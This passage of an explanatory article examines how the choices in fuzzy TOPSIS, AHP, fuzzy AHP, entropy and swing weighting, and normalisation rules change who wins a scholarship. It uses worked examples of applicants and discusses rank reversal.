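A different scale can also make the two rules agree on P and Q. Irvanizam's *Application of the fuzzy topsis multi-attribute decision making method to determine scholarship recipients*, a study at Syiah Kuala University in Indonesia, represents "Very High" as (0.8, 0.9, 1), "High" as (0.6, 0.8, 0.8) and "Medium" as (0.4, 0.5, 0.6). That scale is for the importance of criteria, but if the committee applied it to the two interview items without changing the verbal ratings, Q would lead under both rules, by 0.800 to 0.704 on typical values and by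 0.733 to 0.704 on centroids.

A committee could instead build the scale with the people who will use it. *Building Interval Type-2 Fuzzy Membership Function* (2025) proposes doing this with a deck of cards, because the meaning of such words is subjective. This takes time, and two interviewers on the same panel might need different scales. But if a student asks why "High" is worth 0.7, the committee would have a better answer than that it found the scale in a paper.

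### How much depends on defuzzification?

P and Q are a contrived pair, with weights chosen to make the result close. Yatsalo, Korobov and colleagues estimated how often such reversals happen in random problems. They generated 1,000 problems, each with four options, four criteria and ratings from a seven-word scale, and ranked the options with a fuzzy version of PROMETHEE. They then changed only the defuzzification rule, from the centroid to an average that counts a triangle's typical value twice. This changed the order in 14.4% of the problems and the winner in 5.6%.

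The arithmetic before that step also affects the result. If a formula uses the same fuzzy number twice, the usual shortcut treats the two as unrelated. Subtracting (1, 2, 3) from itself then gives (−2, 0, 2), when the answer should be 0. Yatsalo, Radaev and colleagues (2024), in *A family of fuzzy multi-criteria sorting models FTOPSIS-Sort*, tested how this affects a version of fuzzy TOPSIS that sorts options into classes, using 20,000 random problems in each setting. In one setting with word ratings, switching between the same two defuzzification rules moved at least one option to a different class in 80% of the problems with the shortcut and 13% with the correct arithmetic.

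Although they specialize in fuzzy methods, they advise anyone who has only the shortcut version to use ordinary TOPSIS instead. Their figures don't apply directly to Chen's version, where the distances are already ordinary numbers, or to a ranked list of students. The simulations also use random problems, which have no right answer, so they show how often a technical choice matters but not which choice is best.

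The timing of defuzzification can also affect the ranking. *Defuzzify firstly or finally* (2014) gives examples from DEMATEL, a method for mapping how factors influence each other, in which the fuzzy and ordinary versions rank the same factors differently.

### More elaborate fuzzy sets

Triangular numbers are the simplest of many ways to represent a fuzzy judgement. In an intuitionistic fuzzy set, each judgement has a degree of membership and a degree of non-membership. The two can't add up to more than 1, and the remainder counts as hesitation. An interview might be good to degree 0.7 and not good to degree 0.2, with 0.1 for hesitation. Pythagorean fuzzy sets require only that the squares of the two degrees add up to no more than 1, which allows 0.8 and 0.5 together. Neutrosophic sets use three separate degrees, for truth, indeterminacy and falsity.

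Fujita and Smarandache describe research that pairs one of these sets with a decision technique to see what "novel and practically meaningful outcomes" emerge. The benefit to an interviewer is unclear, because few people could say whether a student was "not good" to degree 0.2 or 0.25. In practice, somebody would probably supply another table to convert words into pairs or triples of degrees, and the committee would have more numbers that none of its members had chosen.

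Longer tables are also harder to check. Madi and colleagues compare Chen's method with one by Yuen, in which assessors choose a word and then a qualifier such as "Little Below" or "Quite Above". The printed scale has 29 triangles, and one of them, (3.02, 2.5, 3.99), has a typical value below its lowest value. The middle number should presumably be 3.5. A committee could easily spot this error in a table of five rows but might well miss it among 29.

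The two methods ranked three made-up options in the same order. This is weak evidence about what the extra detail adds, because every rating in the comparison used the neutral qualifier, "Absolutely". Madi and colleagues say the value of the additional effort, especially the experts' time, has yet to be established.

### Is there evidence that fuzzy rankings are better?

If a fuzzy ranking agreed with an ordinary one, that would suggest the fuzzy version is unnecessary, and if they disagreed, the comparison wouldn't show which is right. Better evidence might come from asking two panels to rate the same applicants, once in words with ranges and once on a plain five-point scale, and seeing which method made the panels agree more. None of the fuzzy studies above does this. *Application of Fuzzy TOPSIS Method in Scholarship Interview* concludes that the method can make the choice of recipients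 "more powerful and assured", but its interview case illustrates the steps, which shows only that the calculation can be done.

Irvanizam's scholarship example can be checked more directly because it includes the data. Ten students compete for seven awards on grades, credits, number of dependants and parental income. The study sorts exact incomes into five bands, assigns each band a word and a triangular fuzzy number, and reduces each fuzzy number to a single value before applying TOPSIS. An income of 1,000,000 rupiah scores 0.15 and an income one rupiah higher scores 0.35, while incomes of 1,500,000 and 2,000,000 rupiah get the same score. The conversion to words thus creates sharp boundaries in data that had none, although Zadeh intended fuzzy sets for classes without sharp boundaries.

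The fuzzy scores did not change who got the money. When the exact incomes go through the same TOPSIS steps instead, the same seven students win and only third and fourth place swap.

The study also treats parental income as a benefit criterion, so a richer family improves a student's score. This choice made a large difference. Student S10, who has the lowest grades, the fewest credits and the highest family income, comes fourth and gets one of the seven awards. In an earlier weighted-sum ranking of the same ten students, S4 got an award and S10 did not. Irvanizam calls the two results "slightly different", but S4 lost the scholarship in the new ranking. If higher income lowers the score instead, with every other step unchanged, S10 drops from fourth to last, and S8 rises from last to sixth and gets an award.

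## Where do the weights come from?

Every ranking so far has started from weights that were already fixed. A committee can choose its weights directly, derive them from pairwise comparisons of the criteria, derive them from a fuzzy version of those comparisons, or use a formula to calculate them from the applicants' data. The first four scholarship applicants, Ana, Bilal, Clara and Dmitri, can illustrate how much the choice of method matters. There are still two awards, need still means family income, and the scores stay on the same fixed scales, so only the weights change.

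### Choosing the numbers directly

The simplest way to get weights is to ask people how important each criterion is. *Method Chunks Selection by Multicriteria Techniques* (2009) describes one version, SMART, in which people give each criterion a value from 1 to 100 and then work out its relative importance. If a committee gives 100 to grades, 60 to need and 40 to the interview, the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

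The committee is clearly responsible for these weights, because it can't claim that they came from anywhere else. The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) separates "decision stakeholders", whose preferences go into the model, from subject experts, who advise on how well each option performs and should not express preferences in that role. A teacher could tell a scholarship committee what a grade of 85 indicates about a student, but the people who will defend the awards should decide how much weight to give grades relative to poverty. By this distinction, the nine experts whose comparisons produced the Turkish charity's weights were acting as decision stakeholders, not as subject experts.

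The drawback is that a committee member may have no clear idea why need deserves 60 and not 45. AHP is meant to avoid this problem by having members answer smaller questions.

### Comparing two criteria at a time

In AHP, people compare two criteria at a time and say how much more important one is than the other. Equal importance counts as 1, and "moderately", "strongly", "very strongly" and "extremely" more important count as 3, 5, 7 and 9. If the committee judges grades moderately more important than need, grades strongly more important than the interview, and need moderately more important than the interview, the scores are 3, 5 and 3. The reverse comparisons get the reciprocals, 1/3, 1/5 and 1/3.

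| | Grades | Need | Interview | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Need | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 0.26 |
| Interview | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.10 |

Saaty's method takes the weights from the table's principal eigenvector, the set of weights that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table. With three criteria, the same weights can be found by multiplying the numbers in each row, taking the cube root, and dividing each root by the sum of all three. The cube roots here are 2.47, 1 and 0.41. With the resulting weights, Ana scores 0.68, Bilal 0.64, Clara 0.60 and Dmitri 0.53, so Ana and Bilal get the awards.

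The three answers don't quite fit together. If grades are three times as important as need, and need is three times as important as the interview, grades should be nine times as important as the interview, but the committee said five. AHP measures this kind of mismatch with a consistency ratio:

consistency index = (λ − n)/(n − 1)

consistency ratio = consistency index / random index

Here n is the number of criteria and λ is the table's largest eigenvalue, which equals n when the answers are perfectly consistent and exceeds it otherwise. In the example λ is 3.039, so the index is 0.019. The random index is the average for tables filled with random answers. Saaty and Tran (2007), in *On the Invalidity of Fuzzifying Numerical Judgments in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, put it at 0.52 for three criteria, based on 50,000 simulated tables, which makes the ratio 0.037. Chan, Sun and Chung (2019),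 in *When should Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process be used instead of Analytic Hierarchy Process?*, use 0.609, which makes the ratio 0.032. Both ratios are well under the usual limit of 0.10.

That limit is fairly generous. If the committee had answered four where its other answers implied nine, the ratio would still have been only 0.07. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009) allow "a modicum" of inconsistency in *Addressing Criticisms of the AHP*, and Saaty and Tran argue that people who had to be perfectly consistent could never take in new knowledge that changed their preferences.

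### A consistent committee can still be wrong

A second, hypothetical committee has exactly the opposite views. It considers the interview moderately more important than need and strongly more important than grades, and need moderately more important than grades. Its weights are 0.10 for grades, 0.26 for need and 0.64 for the interview, and the awards go to Bilal and Dmitri. Its consistency ratio is identical to the first committee's. The ratio is useful for checking that a committee's answers fit together, but it can't show that either committee had good reasons for them.

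Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, even when a correct answer exists. Saaty and Tran take four quantities of 12, 6, 1.33 and 1. Because the scale stops at 9, a judge can't record that the first is 12 times the last. In their example, one perfectly consistent set of answers makes the two smallest quantities equal, while an inconsistent set recovers all four proportions to three decimal places.

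When a ratio is too high, Saaty and Tran recommend finding the answer that fits worst and asking the person who gave it to reconsider. If nobody is willing to change an answer, the decision should wait. They also point out that an analyst could alter answers without asking anyone until the ratio was low enough. The resulting weights would pass the test but would no longer reflect the committee's judgments.

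The analyst also chooses the number each word stands for. If "moderately" counted as 2 and "strongly" as 3, the first committee's answers would give grades a weight of 0.54 instead of 0.64. In *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, Mazurek and Calvo (2025) found a real case where such a choice changes the ranking. In a NASA manual, astronauts compared features of a space habitat and marked only which of each pair was more important. NASA counted each mark as 2, which, on six of the features, ranks trash removal just above a room table, with a consistency ratio of 0.08. Counting each mark as 6 puts the table ahead with the same answers. They proved that this can't happen if the weights come from geometric means (the row-and-root shortcut above), which can differ from the eigenvector when there are more than three criteria.

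Bana e Costa and Vansnick raise a more basic doubt about what the weights from the eigenvector mean. They ask whether the weights preserve the order of the judgements. If the committee thinks grades outweigh the interview by more than they outweigh need, the ratio of the grades weight to the interview weight should be larger than the ratio of the grades weight to the need weight. In the example it is, at 6.1 against 2.5, but a low consistency ratio does not guarantee this, so the order needs a separate check.

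If one committee member thinks grades are three times as important as need and another thinks the reverse, their grades-to-need ratios are 3 and 1/3. The ordinary average is 1.67, which favours grades, but averaging the need-to-grades ratios also gives 1.67, which favours need. AHP therefore uses the geometric mean, which gives 1, or equal importance, in both directions. As with the charity's averaged weights, though, nobody will be able to defend this compromise unless somebody adopts it as the committee's own.

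### Fewer questions with the best-worst method

In AHP, people compare every pair of criteria, so eight criteria require 28 comparisons. The best-worst method, which Jafar Rezaei published in 2015, requires 13. People name the most and least important criteria, then compare the most important with each of the others and each of the others with the least important. The method then finds the weights that minimize the largest difference between any answer and the corresponding ratio of weights.

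With three criteria, the best-worst method and AHP require the same three comparisons. The best-worst weights for the first committee are 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11, and Ana and Bilal still win. With more criteria, the best-worst method mainly saves effort, which could matter if tired members start answering at random. The lines of responsibility are the same as in AHP, except that every comparison uses one of two reference criteria, so a committee should be ready to explain why it chose those two.

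### Fuzzy AHP and the disappearing interview

Fuzzy AHP replaces each answer with a triangular fuzzy number, so that 3 might become (2, 3, 4), because nobody knows exactly how much more important grades are. Several methods turn such a table into weights, and the most popular is extent analysis, which Chang introduced in 1996. *Dealing with the problem of null weights and scores* (Lima-Junior and Carpinetti, 2019) cites a review of 190 publications that found it in 57% of fuzzy AHP applications.

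1. **Add up each row and divide by the total for the table.** If every answer extends 1 either side, this gives fuzzy weights of (0.38, 0.61, 0.94) for grades, (0.18, 0.29, 0.47) for need and (0.08, 0.10, 0.15) for the interview.
2. **Ask how far each weight could be at least as large as each of the others.** The answer is 1 if its typical value is at least as high, 0 if its whole range lies below the other's, and otherwise the height at which the two triangles cross. Need gets 0.22 against grades. The interview gets 0 against both, because its range stops at 0.15.
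3. **Keep each criterion's lowest result and rescale.** The results of 1, 0.22 and 0 become weights of 0.82, 0.18 and 0.

The committee said only that the interview was less important than grades and need, but the formula treats it as irrelevant. Bilal, who had the best interview, loses his award to Clara, who had the worst.

| Method, from the same three answers | Grades | Need | Interview | Awards |
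|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AHP | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.10 | Ana, Bilal |
| Extent analysis, answers ±1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.00 | Ana, Clara |
| Extent analysis, answers ±2 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.05 | Ana, Bilal |
| Centre of each fuzzy weight, answers ±1 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.10 | Ana, Bilal |

Wang, Luo and Hua drew attention to these zeros in 2008. According to Lima-Junior and Carpinetti, they used numerical examples to argue that nobody should estimate weights this way. The second step causes the problem because it measures whether one weight might be as large as another, while the committee wants to know how large each one is. More precise answers make the ranges overlap less, so a criterion is more likely to receive a weight of zero. In one of Lima-Junior and Carpinetti's test problems, two criteria with intended weights of 0.7 and 0.3 received weights of 1 and 0.

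A good reply to this objection is to change the second step. Ahmed and Kılıç proposed in 2015 to take the centre of each fuzzy weight instead. When Lima-Junior and Carpinetti compared five versions on 12 problems, the 2015 version came closest to the intended weights overall and produced no zeros. So the zeros are a problem with extent analysis, the most widely used technique, rather than with fuzzy AHP in general.

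Zhü (2014), in *Fuzzy analytic hierarchy process*, attacked the whole approach, arguing that its arithmetic conflicts with both fuzzy set theory and the principles of AHP, that it has no generally accepted way to rank fuzzy numbers, and that it has no way to check whether its results are valid. Fedrizzi and Krejčí (2015), in *A note on the paper 'Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process'*, called his evidence and reasoning "very poor and far from proving the fallacy of fuzzy AHP", and Chan and colleagues find the rebuttal convincing. The rebuttal may be right about the theory, but the ranking problem still matters in practice to anyone giving out awards. In the example of P and Q, two ordinary defuzzification rules picked different winners.

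Saaty and Tran tested AHP and a fuzzy version of it on a problem with known answers. About 30 people compared how much Americans consume of seven drinks, and the AHP weights came close to the official statistics. For water, AHP gave 0.327 and the fuzzy version 0.358, against a true share of 0.330. Over all seven drinks, the errors add up to 0.04 for AHP and 0.10 for the fuzzy version, although the fuzzy answers were more consistent. Saaty invented AHP, and the fuzzy procedure was not extent analysis, so this test alone shouldn't decide whether fuzzy weights are better. Later, Ahmed and Kılıç (2024), in *Does fuzzification of pairwise comparisons in analytic hierarchy process add any value?*, also found that ordinary AHP generally did significantly better than existing fuzzy versions. Their finding is notable because they had repaired one of those versions themselves. They still saw possible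 benefits of fuzzification worth investigating.

The choice between ordinary and fuzzy AHP often makes little difference to how the criteria rank. Chan and colleagues compared ordinary AHP with a fuzzy version that uses geometric means, on comparison tables with acceptable consistency. At the widest setting they tried, where each answer extended 0.9 either side, the two methods ranked the criteria identically in 73% of the three-criterion tables and 65% of the four-criterion ones. Published scales can be wider. The one in Lima-Junior and Carpinetti's worked example turns 3 into (1, 3, 5), which extends 2 either side.

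There is no true figure to test scholarship weights against, as there was for drinks, so we are left asking who chose them. The committee gave the same three answers in every row of the table above, so whoever picked the technique and the widths decided between Bilal and Clara.

### Letting the data decide

Some formulas ask nobody anything. Entropy weighting, the best known, calculates weights from how much the applicants differ on each criterion, and people often call such weights "objective". For each criterion:

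1. Divide each applicant's score by the column total, to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on.
2. Calculate the entropy, E = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)/ln m, where m is the number of applicants. If everyone has the same score, E is 1.
3. Take 1 − E for each criterion, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

A criterion gets more weight when the applicants' scores on it are more unequal. For the original four applicants, whose family incomes range from 900 to 3,000 a month, need gets the highest weight. Suppose instead that all four come from poor families, with incomes of 1,000 for Ana, 1,200 for Bilal, 1,100 for Clara and 900 for Dmitri, and that their grades and interviews are unchanged. Then a fifth student applies, with a grade of 80, a good interview and a family income of 3,800.

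| Applicants | Grades | Need | Interview | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.19 | Bilal, Dmitri |
| Four from poor families | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.44 | Ana, Bilal |
| The same, plus one better-off applicant | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.11 | Ana, Dmitri |

Need counts for almost nothing in the second row because everyone is poor, but it dominates in the third because one person isn't. Bilal loses his award because the newcomer applied, even though she comes last. In the original pool, a family income lower by 1,000 a month makes up for 31 grade points, while among the four poor applicants it makes up for about a quarter of one point. It's hard to imagine a committee choosing either rate, let alone both.

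It can make sense to base a criterion's weight partly on how much the applicants differ on it. If all the applicants are equally poor, need can't help to choose between them. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), makes a similar point about buying a family car. Safety may be very important, but it should get a low weight if all the cars on the list are about equally safe. But this advice is for scores that run from 0 for the worst option on the list to 100 for the best, where even a trivial difference fills the whole scale. On a fixed scale, similar incomes already get similar scores, so reducing the weight as well discounts need twice. The guidance also tells people to consider how much the difference matters to them, which can't be calculated from the applicants' data.

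There are many formulas for calculating weights from the data, and their results differ. *Enhancing Decision Analysis with a Large Language Model* (2024) presents a software library that calculates weights in several ways and prompts a chatbot to comment on them. In the example, the chatbot reported no consensus on which criteria mattered most, and said that one method, CILOS, gave two criteria far more weight than the other methods did. It also suggested that another method might be giving "generous importance to all criteria", which is impossible if the weights add up to 1.

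Entropy weights are objective in the sense that anyone who calculates them from the same data will get the same numbers. But somebody decided that the criteria on which applicants differ most should count most, and that is a judgement about who deserves a scholarship, even if nobody on the committee noticed making it. If Bilal asks why need had a weight of 0.76, the answer is that a richer student applied, which increased the variation in need among the applicants.

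### Asking about a change instead of a criterion

In both direct rating and AHP, the committee judges how important need is compared with grades, without specifying how much need or how large a difference in grades. With the AHP weights and an income scale that runs from 4,000 a month down to zero, an income that is 1,000 lower makes up for 5 grade points. If the scale started at 8,000, the same answers would give the same weights, but the same difference in income would make up for only 2.5 points, and the committee can't have meant both.

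In swing weighting, people value a stated change on each criterion. The committee imagines an applicant at the worst level of every criterion, with a grade of 50, a family income of 4,000 and the worst possible interview, and decides which criterion it would most want to move to its best level. It might pick income, from 4,000 to nothing, and give that change 100 points. If it then decides that raising the grade from 50 to 100 is worth 80 points and moving the interview from worst to best is worth 20, dividing by the total gives weights of 0.4 for grades, 0.5 for need and 0.1 for the interview. With these weights, Bilal and Dmitri get the awards.

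These answers are easier to check than a statement about importance. Since 80 and 20 make 100, improving the grade and the interview together should seem as valuable as the change in income. *Prioritising data items for business analytics* (2020) used this kind of check in a human resources project, where participants could do the weighting with cards on large sheets of paper. The committee can also work out that 1,000 a month now makes up for about 16 grade points, and reconsider if that seems too much. Trade-off weighting, a related technique, starts from that kind of comparison. The committee considers two imaginary applicants who differ on only two criteria, and the weights are adjusted until they match its view of the pair.

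The British guidance says that weights "must not be derived from their relative importance alone". *Prioritising data items for business analytics* is less strict. It says that AHP and several other methods would have been equally appropriate technically, and that it chose swing weighting mainly because the method needs few pairwise comparisons and is transparent to non-experts. Transparency is a strong reason to use swing weighting for a scholarship, since a rejected student can understand and dispute a claim that one change is worth more than another.

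*Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), which concerns an invasive species, objects that the method's questions involve unnatural cases, with every attribute but one at its worst. An example would be a student with a grade of 50, a terrible interview and no family income, and few committees have met one. The study used a more general method that allows more realistic comparisons, and it kept a range of possible weights where its expert's answers did not determine exact ones. A committee could do the same and check whether the awards change within the range.

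The timing of the committee's answers also matters. The British guidance defines each swing by the best and worst options under review, so a committee that followed it exactly would have to see the applications first, which carries the same risk as picking a method after seeing the lists. If the end points are fixed, the committee can set the weights before anyone applies. According to the Government Analysis Function, public bodies that use these methods to evaluate tenders already finish the model, including the weights, before they consider any bids.

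## How does the choice of scale change who wins?

Even if a committee fixes its weights before anyone applies, the choice of scale can still change who wins, because each weight multiplies a score that depends on the scale. Students A, B and C from the earlier example are competing for two awards. A has a grade average of 3.9 and a family income of 6 thousand a month, B has 3.7 and 4 thousand, and C has 3.0 and 2 thousand. The committee uses a weighted sum, keeps the weights at 0.6 for grades and 0.4 for income, and changes only the normalisation rule.

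### Four scaling rules

In these formulas, x is the applicant's own grade or income. "Highest", "lowest" and "sum of squares" refer to everyone in the current pool.

| Rule | Benefit criterion | Cost criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Division by the maximum | x / highest | lowest / x |
| Min-max | (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | (highest − x) / (highest − lowest) |
| Vector | x / √(sum of squares) | 1 − x / √(sum of squares) |
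| Fixed | (x − bottom) / (top − bottom) | (top − x) / (top − bottom) |

The first three rules depend on who is in the applicant pool. With fixed scaling, the committee chooses the bottom and top of each scale in advance, here 0 and 4 for grades and 0 and 10,000 for income.

| Rule | A | B | C | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division by the maximum | 0.733 | 0.769 | 0.862 | C, B |
| Min-max | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.400 | B, A |
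| Vector | 0.459 | 0.547 | 0.585 | C, B |
| Fixed | 0.745 | 0.795 | 0.770 | B, C |

C comes first under division by the maximum and last under min-max, and A gets an award only under min-max. Min-max gives 0 to the lowest value in the pool, however good it is, so C gets no credit for a grade average of 3.0. Division by the maximum converts that average to 0.77, because it is 77% of A's, the highest in the pool.

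These formulas also come in several versions. *Managing Critical Rank Reversals in TOPSIS* (Shih, Shyur and Hu, 2026) scores a cost criterion as 1 − x/highest, while the table above uses lowest/x. Public buyers, who often score bids on price and quality, have even more formulas to choose from. *A Comparative Study of Formulas for Choosing the Economically Most Advantageous Tender* (Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij, 2017) examined 38 and concluded that the choice "critically affects which bid wins".

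Naming the ranking method doesn't identify the scale either. Costa and colleagues describe TOPSIS with vector scaling, as its inventors did, but the web application they built for it uses min-max scaling. With vector scaling, C and B win the awards. With min-max, the closeness coefficients are 0.679 for B, 0.600 for A and 0.400 for C, so A replaces C. A committee that reports only that it used TOPSIS hasn't told A or C enough to check the result, and the committee itself may not know which scale its software used.

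### The applicant who comes last and moves an award

Suppose a fourth student, D, applies with a grade average of 2.0 and a family income of 6 thousand. D has the worst grades in the pool and ties with A for the highest income, so D is no better than any other applicant on either criterion.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max, without D | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.400 | – | B, A |
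| Min-max, with D | 0.600 | 0.737 | 0.716 | 0 | B, C |
| Fixed, without D | 0.745 | 0.795 | 0.770 | – | B, C |
| Fixed, with D | 0.745 | 0.795 | 0.770 | 0.460 | B, C |

Under min-max, D's application moves the second award from A to C. D's grade extends the grade scale downwards, so C's 3.0 now scores 0.53 instead of 0. Any new applicant with a grade below 2.55 and a family income between 2 and 6 thousand would have the same effect. C therefore has a reason to persuade a weak student to apply. If the committee later finds that D wasn't eligible and reruns the formula, the award goes back to A.

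D changes nothing under fixed scaling, or under division by the maximum, which uses only the best value in each column. A different newcomer can change the result under division by the maximum. Suppose E applies instead, with a grade of 1.5 and a family income of 1 thousand. E's family is the poorest, so C's income score falls from 1 to 0.5. The totals become 0.669 for B, 0.667 for A, 0.662 for C and 0.631 for E. E comes last, but C drops from first to third and loses the award to A.

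### What one grade point is worth

The trade-off rate explains these changes. Under min-max without D, the grades span 0.9 points, so one grade point adds 0.6/0.9 = 0.667 to the score. The incomes span 4 thousand, so each thousand less in monthly income adds 0.4/4 = 0.1. One grade point therefore offsets 6.67 thousand of extra monthly income. When D applies, the grade range grows to 1.9, and a grade point adds only 0.316. The income range stays the same, so one grade point offsets only 3.16 thousand.

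| Rule | Income that one grade point makes up for | Order of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Vector, without D | 1.82 thousand | C, B, A |
| Vector, with D | 2.22 thousand | C, B, A |
| Min-max, with D | 3.16 thousand | B, C, A |
| Fixed | 3.75 thousand | B, C, A |
| Min-max, without D | 6.67 thousand | B, A, C |

A's grades are 0.9 higher than C's, and A's family has 4 thousand more. A ranks above C only if 0.9 of a grade point makes up for more than 4 thousand, which requires a rate above 4.44. Similarly, B ranks above C if the rate is above 2.86, and A ranks above B if it is above 10. For any rule in this table, comparing the rate with these three thresholds gives the order.

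The table omits division by the maximum because, with that formula, the score doesn't change at a constant rate as income changes. A fall in income from 6 to 4 thousand adds 0.067 to the score, while a fall from 4 to 2 thousand adds 0.2, three times as much. The Turkish charity's weighted sum used this formula for income, which is why nearly all the credit went to families with almost no income.

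Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, proves the general result for min-max. When the pool changes, every remaining score on a criterion becomes a × (old score) + b, where a is the old range divided by the new one. When D applies, a is 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 for grades and 1 for income, so every gap in grade scores shrinks by about half and every gap in income scores stays the same. The order on each criterion never changes, so a student who beats another on both grades and income stays ahead whoever applies. The ranking can flip only for pairs like A and C, where each student is better on one criterion.

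An extreme value can have a much larger effect. If a student with a grade of 3.0 and a family income of 50 thousand joined the original three, the income range would grow from 4 to 48 thousand, and one grade point would make up for 80 thousand of income. Family income would then barely affect the ranking, and the order would become A, B, C, which would disadvantage the poorer students.

Published weights therefore mean little unless the scale is published with them. To reproduce the fixed-scale ranking of A, B and C with min-max, a committee would have to announce weights of 0.46 for grades and 0.54 for income. With D in the pool, it would need 0.64 and 0.36. A grade point is worth the same under both of these pairs as under the fixed-scale weights, but a reader would think that a committee using 0.46 and 0.54 cared more about poverty than about grades, and that a committee using either of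 the other pairs cared more about grades.

The effect of the scale is worth checking before the deadline. In *Random Effects of Scoring Price in a Tender Evaluation*, a barrister's note on a common price formula, Bowsher (2015) observes that bidders agree to the evaluation process at the outset, so it is usually too late to raise such problems at the end. A student is less likely than a company to notice them in time.

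### Rank reversal since 1983

D causes a rank reversal, a change in the order of two applicants when a third joins or leaves. Mazurek and Calvo trace the systematic study of the problem to Belton and Gear in 1983. Belton and Gear showed that in AHP, adding a copy or near copy of one option could change the order of the others. In the version of AHP they examined, an option's score on each criterion was its share of the total for all the options.

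When marks are divided by column totals, adding an applicant with the same marks as the leader can change who wins. Suppose one applicant scores 9 and 2 on two equally weighted tests, and another scores 3 and 7. Dividing each mark by the total for its test, 12 or 9, and averaging the results gives them 0.486 and 0.514, so the second is ahead. If a third applicant has the same marks as the second, the totals rise to 15 and 16, and the first applicant leads by 0.363 to 0.319 and would win if there were only one award. This happens because the third applicant nearly doubles the total for the test on which the second is strong, so each mark on that test counts for much less.

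Saaty and Vargas replied that a new option may legitimately change the context of a decision. They also proposed an "ideal mode", a form of division by the maximum that compares each option with the best one on each criterion. A copy of an existing option can't raise the best score, so adding one no longer changes the order. But a new option that does raise it, like E, can still reverse the order.

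Dyer, a critic of AHP, treated many of its rank reversals as violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a preference between two options shouldn't depend on a third. Triantaphyllou reported reversals in another method, TOPSIS, in 2000, and *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023) says that some type occurs in "virtually every" method. It also proves that, under the ranking method it proposes, adding enough options can reverse the order of two existing ones if neither is at least as good as the other on every criterion.

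Fuzzy ratings have the same problem. The usual fuzzy TOPSIS formula divides each rating by the highest upper value any applicant has on that criterion, so the scale depends on the pool unless someone always gets the top verbal rating. Chen's fixed ideal of 1 doesn't prevent this, because the ratings are divided before they are compared with it. Shih and colleagues cite an example of rank reversal in fuzzy VIKOR, another distance-based method, and work showing that TOPSIS with interval ratings is also vulnerable to it.

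In the NASA case that Mazurek and Calvo reported in 2025, assigning a different number to "more important" changed the ranking without any new option being added. In 2026, Shih and colleagues objected that many published demonstrations involve options that each do best on something, so any of them could come first under some set of weights. This is also true of A, B and C, but the objection wouldn't help A, because the committee chose its weights to decide between students who are each better on something, and those weights didn't change when D applied.

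### How often does it happen?

Pool-dependent scoring is common in public purchasing. *Conditions for rank reversal in supplier selection* reports that purchasers are sometimes required to give the best bid on each criterion the maximum score and to score the others relative to it. Schotanus, van den Engh and colleagues (2022), in *Supplier selection with rank reversal in public tenders*, report that practitioners often say reversal is rare when defending methods that allow it.

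The evidence depends heavily on what counts as a reversal. *Closing a 17-Year Gap* ran three tests on 27 worked examples from 20 published methods, using each example's original data and scaling as far as these could be reconstructed.

| Test | Examples that failed |
|---|---|
| Make each losing option somewhat worse and see whether the winner stays first | 1 of 27 |
| Rank every pair of options alone and look for circles, such as X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X | 4 of 27 |
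| Rebuild the full ranking from those pairs and compare it with the original | 13 of 27 |

The first result is reassuring for a committee with one award, but a scholarship cut-off is often further down the list. In another of the paper's examples, which ranked nine cryptocurrencies with TOPSIS, Bitcoin stayed first no matter how the others got worse. But when the three currencies immediately below it were compared in pairs, each beat one of the other two and lost to the other. With two awards, the second would have depended on which of those three were in the pool.

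Min-max fails the third test with just A, B and C. When only two students compete, the better one on each criterion scores 1 and the other scores 0, so whoever has the better grades wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Comparing them in pairs gives the order A, B, C, but ranking all three together puts B first. Most of the failures in the audit arose in a similar way, because the methods took their scale or reference points from the students being compared.

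Still, 13 out of 27 isn't the chance that a late application will change who wins, because reducing a pool to two is a much bigger change than adding one person, and the examples were originally chosen to demonstrate methods.

Edalatpanah's experiment is closer to the scholarship problem. It used eight invented suppliers, five criteria and min-max scaling. Edalatpanah removed each supplier in turn, then restored all eight and added one that was worse than the others on every criterion. Four of these nine changes caused reversals, affecting nine pairs in total, and three of those pairs reversed when the worst supplier was added. These results use Edalatpanah's own scoring rule, which adjusts each score towards the supplier's average. With an ordinary weighted sum, the same data and weights reverse four pairs across three of the nine tests, and none when the worst supplier is added. Whether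 a particular newcomer changes the order of the others therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as the scale.

Costa and colleagues ranked ten options using TOPSIS with min-max scaling, then added a weak eleventh. The new option came last, but the option previously in third place moved up to first, and the one in sixth fell to ninth. They describe the new option as dominated by all the others, although it beats one of them on two of the four criteria. That doesn't affect the main result, since the new option was well short of winning.

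Simulations have mostly compared methods rather than scaling rules. Shih and colleagues cite one by Zanakis and colleagues, which tested eight methods and found that the weighted sum and the weighted product did best, ahead of TOPSIS, four versions of AHP and ELECTRE. Shyur and Shih (2024), in *Resolving Rank Reversal in TOPSIS*, discuss one by Senouci and colleagues of a choice between seven mobile network connections on five criteria. Two of the scaling rules produced no reversals, but this doesn't rule out reversals in cases the simulation didn't test, and Shyur and Shih dispute that these rules prevent them.

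Shyur and Shih also complain that many studies rely on simple invented examples or simulations, which leaves the practical importance of reversal unclear. Some examples are also wrong. Mazurek and Calvo illustrate a reversal in an additive model by removing a criterion on which every option scores the same and rescaling the other weights. In a plain weighted sum, these steps multiply every gap between options by the same number, so the order can't change.

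A scholarship office could get better evidence from its own files by removing one unsuccessful applicant at a time from each past round and counting how often the list of winners changed.

### When is it fair to compare applicants with the pool?

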